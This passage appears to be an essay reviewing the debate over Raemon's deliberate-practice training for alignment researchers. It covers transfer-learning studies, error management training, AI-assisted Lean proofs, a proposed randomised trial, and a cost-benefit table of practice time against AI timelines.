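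The commenter gives Darwin as an example. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, as almost all naturalists did, that species were permanent and had separate origins. He used feedback on the voyage by trying to predict what rock formations would look like before he reached them, and the commenter grants that this habit may have helped him notice small differences that others missed. But he wasn't considering the hypothesis that species change, and the commenter can't see what feedback would have led him to it, or what training would make somebody better at such a step. Physics puzzles don't seem to be the answer, because they supply the question.

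On this view, the harm comes from pressure to show progress. People founding a science may have to stay confused for years, often without being able to explain what confuses them. Colleagues think the work is pointless, funding is hard to find, and most people dislike being confused. Researchers who also have to meet checkable targets will tend to drop the questions that confuse them, or replace a vague idea with the nearest formally defined concept. A theorist puzzled by agency might settle for "something that maximises a utility function", because economists have many theorems about that, and stop noticing what the phrase leaves out.

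The commenter points out that alignment researchers still haven't agreed on precise meanings for "agency", "optimization" and "deception", and that Darwin and Carnot founded their fields with books containing almost no mathematics. The commenter suspects that curiosity and obsession keep people working through the years when a field is still confused, and that drills are a poor way to produce either.

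A second critic agreed, and thought alignment research had gone wrong more by attending to feedback than by neglecting it. People who practise with tight feedback tend to pick trivial problems, such as simple video games, and this critic doubted that was a coincidence.

Raemon replied that the proposal was about training, and that researchers should not choose their actual research by how easily they can check it. Many already do, Raemon added, drifting towards machine learning experiments because those look like real work and neglecting the harder problems. Raemon saw the remaining option as following one's curiosity for years and hoping to turn out to have good taste. Raemon likened this to a lottery, but would still want some people to try it if there were nothing better. Raemon also agreed that *Thinking Physics* was inadequate, and expected to give up if six months of work did not produce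 much better exercises.

I think the distinction between training and research answers most of the objection, provided people can keep the two separate, which they may not manage. Someone who has spent a month enjoying clear answers could find an open-ended problem harder to bear afterwards, but neither side had evidence about this. The Darwin example also supports both sides. If predicting rock formations made him a better observer, then small checkable exercises helped him make a discovery that none of them aimed at.

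The second critic then gave a counterexample to their own expectation that good feedback trades off against a good sense of which question to ask next. Michael Faraday got excellent feedback from his experiments and was also excellent at choosing the next question, and the critic conceded that the expectation might be missing something. Faraday's case shows only that one person can have both. Faraday and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so judging Raemon's lottery would require knowing how many people held on to their confusion for decades and found nothing.

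Adam Scholl, who is probably this second critic, has written elsewhere that most of the work that founded new fields involved empirical feedback, often in forms that looked nothing like ordinary scientific practice. This narrows the dispute considerably, because researchers could still practise using checks they invented and only they understand, without having to formalise their ideas for an audience.

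### Proof checkers and AI agents

In the same 2023 discussion, one reader suggested teaching mathematics with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. A doctoral student in mathematics had already tried one. Nobody had formalised the student's area, and after about a week the student had "kinda" managed to define a Poisson point process, a standard model of randomly scattered points. The student went back to working "based on vibes" after deciding the feedback wasn't worth the time.

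That week might go very differently now. Kearns and Roth report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI tools can write rigorous formal proofs from a high-level sketch. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher describes giving Anthropic's Claude a whole paper and telling it to plan the translation of every definition, theorem and proof into Lean. Claude kept a to-do list in a file to keep track of the long job. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, predicts in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026) that people will stop writing Lean and will instead read and audit what AI writes.

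Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but the early-science objection is about the definitions themselves. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, would have the verifier check the answer and a human check the question, because deciding what to ask may be the part people can't outsource. Suppose a theorist defines an agent as anything that reliably reaches the same end state from many starting points. Lean will accept correct theorems about such agents, even though the definition wrongly includes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

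Fast AI-generated proofs can indirectly help theorists choose definitions. A theorist could ask an AI to derive ten consequences of a new definition in an afternoon, and abandon the definition if one of them is absurd. Working by hand, the theorist might not reach the absurd one for weeks. The theorist still has to recognise the absurdity, so faster proofs give them more frequent chances to use their judgement.

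It is less clear how much theorists already benefit. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a theorist who works with David Lorell says that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The models worked best for finding known facts, and were almost always useless for anything novel. Occasionally they finished a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They had also recently become good at coding simple empirical tests, which can give theorists some of the quick feedback that experimenters get. Apart from the coding, the theorist described AI as mostly "Google Search Plus Plus". In another reply in the thread, apparently from Lorell, the writer said the newer Fable and Sol models improved on the existing strengths, but did not assess them on novel work because testing was still under way. The complaint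 about novelty may therefore already be out of date.

Faster research doesn't guarantee faster learning. Miranda wrote because colleagues were arguing over whether AI coding assistants improved their research or only made it feel better. A student who has an agent write a proof finds out whether the theorem is true, but gets no feedback from Lean on their own attempt. Nanda tells beginners to write the code in tutorials themselves and use AI only as a tutor. He also warns that models are bad at criticism, and suggests presenting one's own explanation to them as a stranger's claim that seems wrong.

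To practise judgement, the student could write down the probability that each lemma is true before the agent starts on it, and guess where the proof will get stuck. At two lemmas a day, the student would collect about 500 scored predictions a year.

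## Whether practice carries over to real research, and at what cost

A researcher who predicts which lemmas in their own project will turn out true is practising something close to the job. Solving *Thinking Physics* puzzles is much less like research, so the case for puzzles depends on transfer, which is improvement at one task caused by practising another. Transfer is "near" when the tasks are alike, as when a theorist who has learned to find gaps in proofs about one kind of agent finds them sooner in proofs about another. It is "far" when the tasks differ substantially, and it would be very far if a physics puzzle helped a theorist notice a confusion about agency that would otherwise have wasted months.

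*Transfer Learning in Humans* (niplav, 2024), a review that Raemon commissioned, concludes that far transfer is possible but hard to achieve. For the review, niplav spent about 20 hours looking at 50 papers, skimming 20 and reading 10.

### What experiments on transfer have found

Nineteenth-century educators argued that learning Latin and geometry would make students think logically about everything else, as American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020) recounts. The psychologist Edward Thorndike challenged this idea using students' test scores, and later research on transfer to new problems has not been encouraging either.

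The better results in niplav's review come mostly from long courses. In a 1986 study by Herrnstein and colleagues, Venezuelan school students took a course on decision-making four days a week for a year, while others took a different course. The 895 students then sat three tests of general ability. The gains, measured as Cohen's d, were 0.43, 0.35 and 0.11. A gain of 0.43 puts the average student from the course ahead of about 67% of the comparison group, and a gain of 0.11 ahead of about 54%. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, which makes it more likely that the groups differed from the start.

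Much shorter training can work when it teaches one widely useful rule. Fong and colleagues, also in 1986, taught 347 adults and school students the law of large numbers, which explains why small samples mislead. People who worked through examples of where the rule does and doesn't apply did better on new problems than people who only read a description, by roughly 0.55 standard deviations. They had learned when to use this rule but had not become better thinkers in general.

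Training for a specific job can work far better than any of this. niplav cites a digital tutor, studied for the US defence research agency DARPA, that improved performance in the subject it taught with an effect size of d = 2.81.

These results may understate what a motivated researcher could gain. Most participants in the studies were students or military trainees, and niplav expects many techniques to work better on people who want to improve. Raemon objects that ability tests allow only a minute or two per question, which is too little time for planning to matter. A test with hour-long questions from unrelated fields might reveal a trainable "slow intelligence", but it would be expensive to build and validate.

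Hunches that prove reliable on puzzles may not be reliable in research. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that well-calibrated judgement in one context transfers poorly, if at all, to another, and that nobody should expect to forecast politics better by playing bridge. niplav looked for the research behind this and found only the bridge result, so the general claim is less well supported than it sounds, but it is still reason enough to test such hunches again in research.

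### Training that encourages errors

The most promising method in niplav's review is error management training, in which trainers give little guidance, encourage learners to make mistakes, and have them reflect on what went wrong. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of error management training* (2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, error management training outperformed training that steers learners away from errors, with an effect size (d) of 0.44. The effect was 0.56 on tests given after training and 0.80 on tasks structured differently from the training tasks.

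niplav counts the last figure as far transfer, but the trainees were learning to use software or write programs. Adapting what one knows about a program to an unfamiliar job is a much smaller step than going from a physics textbook to alignment. The comparison was also with a rival kind of training, so the figure doesn't show how much better the method is than no training.

According to niplav, the advantage appeared only when learners got clear feedback about whether they had erred. Software often provides this, because a program crashes or a table comes out in the wrong place, and so do debugging and writing proofs for a checker such as Lean. A theorist exploring bad definitions may not recognise the errors and would then learn nothing from them. The method therefore suits skills that already have quick feedback better than the ones Altair worried about.

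Another experiment suggests why the method works. Keith and Frese (2005), in *Self-regulation in error management training*, taught 55 students to use a computer program and traced the benefit to two habits, controlling one's emotions after a mistake and metacognition. Both would be useful to someone whose proof has just failed. This gives some support to Raemon's focus on metacognition, although the students used it on the program they were learning.

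How often a learner should fail is an open question. When tutoring a beginner in programming, niplav chose assignments the learner would solve about half the time, because a result carries the most information, one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. The result of an exercise that the learner solves 95% of the time carries about 0.29 bits. Raemon's puzzle routine aims for 95%, so a solver who reaches the target learns little from the answer key alone and has to learn mostly by reviewing the reasoning.

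### Raemon's hours and workshops

In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), Raemon reports taking 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at *Thinking Physics* exercises, and 30 to 50 hours over several months to get noticeably better at a video game. The practice was exhausting and used up the best hours of the day, which Raemon also needed for work. Raemon still believed that practice is undervalued because it is unpleasant, but began to look for skills that might "just click" within a week.

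The main candidate was planning. Participants write down their goals, make at least five plans for achieving them, list each plan's assumptions, and roughly estimate what each plan is worth. They then improve the best ones and, if a new plan looks ten times better than their favourite, switch to it. One reader, who had taught courses on decision-making, doubted that plans so much better are common, because other people have already optimised most things. The reader argued that someone who keeps searching for one will often wish they had started work. Raemon replied that the exercise is for ambitious goals with no established way of reaching them.

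Raemon tried these ideas on scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with mentors. A one-day workshop used the physics puzzles, and later individual sessions with three scholars covered making plans and anticipating surprises. Raemon also tried graduate-level science questions, a puzzle game, and finding a bug in a small codebase without running it. The participants lacked such different skills that Raemon wasn't sure one training programme could serve them all. Raemon's report gives no before-and-after scores and doesn't cover whether the scholars' research improved.

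Participants in later three-day workshops spent the first day on puzzles with clear answers, the second on large open problems in their lives, and the third on their ordinary work. A sceptic asked why planning in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game, should resemble useful planning in real life, and said it would be convincing if the training helped people make progress on big problems where they had long been stuck.

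Raemon replied that it was early to tell. After about six months of dedicated practice, Raemon almost never felt stuck on problems that looked impossible, but acknowledged that it is easy to be deluded about this. Colleagues said that Raemon's prompts helped them get unstuck. Raemon had also predicted, six months ahead, only a 10% chance of suggesting in a particular week that a colleague make several plans and pick the best, but did so several times that week. This is good evidence that the habit lasted, unlike many habits from workshops, but it doesn't show that the colleagues chose better plans.

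The most enthusiastic outside report comes from someone building a company around these techniques, who found them far more useful than earlier rationality training. The founder planned to collect data during a research fellowship. Until someone collects such data, the main evidence that the training helps at work is people's impressions. Raemon had set a higher standard, which was that people should be able to tell whether the practice is helping.

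### A trial with randomised problem order

In *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, Raemon proposes a trial that could meet part of that standard. A large group would spend a few months on hard problems from several fields, chosen to be as different as possible. Each problem would take between a couple of hours and a couple of days. Participants would predict whether their current approach would work, and afterwards try to extract lessons that might apply in other fields.

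Raemon wanted each participant to tackle the problems in a random order. For example, half the group might get the chemistry problems first, and the other half might get them last, after physics and programming. If the second half does better at chemistry, practice in the other fields probably helped, because both halves got the same problems and were split at random. Raemon also wanted a control group that skipped the programme.

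Dropouts could bias the comparison. If the weakest participants leave halfway, the people who reach chemistry last will be a stronger group even if they have learned nothing, so the analysis would have to account for everyone who started. The study would also need many participants. An 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.4, near the top of the range for the Venezuelan course, requires about 100 people in each half, while a d of 0.8 requires about 25. Scoring each person on many problems would reduce these numbers somewhat.

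Even a clear success would show only that practice helps people solve unfamiliar puzzles. That is more than anyone has shown so far, but it would not show that practice helps people choose a research question, because the puzzles come with one.

When Raemon proposed the trial in 2023, it was undecided whether the project would continue. The decision depended on what else Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, might do with the time, and on whether anyone would join as a cofounder or full-time test subject. By February 2024, the ideal version of the project involved hiring textbook authors, puzzle designers and expert tutors, and Raemon's main question was whether people would pay enough to cover their salaries. The work that followed was part-time and much smaller than the trial.

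### Whether practice is still the better bet

Raemon later conceded that there is no robust scientific evidence that deliberate practice improves thinking, especially on open-ended conceptual questions. But people still have to choose how to spend their time, and Raemon asked whether focused practice with careful attention to feedback is more likely to improve their thinking than years of work in which they almost never find out whether they were wrong. Raemon found it hard to believe that people should do no deliberate practice at all.

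That is a good argument for practice over doing nothing, but people can also build skill through real research. One commenter compared separate thinking practice to lifting weights, and preferred to build strength through activities that already require it. Someone who reflects on real work trains the relevant skills by default and gets useful work done in the meantime. The commenter accepted that special training makes sense when the work gives poor feedback or a person isn't yet skilled enough to do it. Both conditions apply to many newcomers to alignment theory, while an experimenter who gets results every day has less reason to seek out practice puzzles.

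Another commenter thought that most useful knowledge is specific to a field. Given general advice such as "break the skill into sub-skills", a person who knows nothing about the field will see too many ways to do it and won't know how to choose. The commenter guessed that about 95% of what makes the advice work is specific to the field. On this view, scientists make discoveries largely because they happened to be interested in the right problem, and general principles prevent bad mistakes but don't produce great work.

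Raemon replies that some skills are useful in more places than others. Learning arithmetic doesn't make anyone better at unrelated tasks, but people can use it wherever numbers matter if they also learn to notice when a problem is really about numbers. Raemon counts noticing confusion and keeping more than one hypothesis in mind among these widely useful skills. The experiment on the law of large numbers fits this modest claim well. In it, varied examples of when to use a habit helped more than a description did, which suggests training people with such examples.

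Raemon agreed that a person with an ordinary goal in an established field should usually study that field. When a music video maker spent half an hour trying to design thinking exercises for the job and came up with little, Raemon suggested studying filmmaking instead. Raemon thought alignment was different because people disagree about which field to study. A newcomer has to choose between machine learning, mathematics and policy before specialist knowledge can help.

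*Accelerated Expertise*, a 2014 book by Hoffman and colleagues, describes how to train specialists with realistic simulations rather than starting from isolated drills. Trainers interview experts to find out how they make decisions, collect a library of difficult cases, and turn the cases into simulations. The book grew out of the need to prepare military recruits quickly, and niplav says such programmes have sometimes cut training time more than tenfold. The training is difficult from the start because simplified lessons, though easier at first, can leave beginners with misunderstandings that slow them down later.

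One reviewer of the book concluded that trainers should abandon deliberate practice in fields without an established list of sub-skills, or where circumstances change too fast to keep such a list up to date. But the book itself recommends deliberate practice as one way to promote transfer, along with varied exercises and explicit analysis of errors. Raemon would combine the approaches by using hard, confusing problems to expose a weakness and then drilling it.

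In alignment, the difficult step is the first one, choosing which experts to learn from. For experimental work, experienced researchers could supply cases of misleading results and the clues that exposed them, and a newcomer could work through these without knowing the outcome. For theoretical work, the experts disagree, so the trainer would first have to decide which of them to copy.

The most demanding view comes from a commenter who could name only two people who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through this kind of training. They were Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher known for mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power. Both taught themselves a lot of technical material, made a habit of finding concrete examples where most people would gloss over a step, asked how they could have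 noticed things faster, and worked on the emotional barriers that stopped them from facing their mistakes. The commenter estimated that the training takes a year or two of full-time effort, spread over three to five years, and thought that occasional short reviews would miss most of the benefit.

Two successes can't show how often the method works, or separate the effects of the thinking habits from those of the technical study. If Soares and Turner succeeded mainly because of the mathematics they studied, their cases support the view of the commenter who stressed specialist knowledge more than Raemon's.

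### What the time would have to buy

Raemon recommends practicing skills that current projects need for about 15 minutes a day, plus at least one longer stretch of practice. In Raemon's experience, 20 hours often brings a beginner's gains in a new skill, and 40 hours has been enough to get past a plateau. This is much less time than the one or two years that Soares and Turner reportedly needed.

Whether any of them pays depends on how long the researcher will be able to use the skill. Forecasts of when AI will do the work of the best human researchers run from a couple of years to well over a decade. Suppose a researcher has four hours of good concentration on each of 250 working days a year, and that AI takes over the work after either two years or fifteen. To break even, practice must raise the output of the remaining research hours by the hours spent practising divided by the hours left:

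| Practice | Hours used | Gain needed if AI takes over in 2 years | Gain needed if AI takes over in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour push | 40 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 15 minutes a day | 62.5 a year | 7% on average | 7% on average |
| One year full time | 1,000 | 100% | 7% |
| Two years full time | 2,000 | Cannot pay back | 15% |

The 40-hour push needs only a small gain to be worthwhile, so it looks like a reasonable gamble on either forecast, provided some of the improvement carries over to real research and lasts. If it only makes someone better at physics puzzles, the time is wasted whatever the time horizon.

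It is less clear whether daily practice is worthwhile if time is short. One LessWrong user, after about six hours of deliberate practice, guessed that continuing would improve their skill by 5 to 10% a year. If 15 minutes a day did the same for research skill, the average gain over the first two years would also be 5 to 10%, a range that includes the 7% required. Over fifteen years, the gains would have much longer to build up. Practice may also take less extra time than the table assumes, because Raemon practises partly by debugging code and deciding what to do that day, which needed doing anyway.

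A year or two of full-time training makes sense mainly on the longer forecast. On the shorter one, a researcher would have to double their output in the second year to make up for the first, and early research may be worth more because it can still influence how people build the systems that take over. The commenter who described Soares and Turner rejects this reasoning, arguing that people whose current work is useless give up nothing by stopping to train. That is true, but researchers need some taste to know whether their work is useless, and those who most need the training may be the least able to judge.
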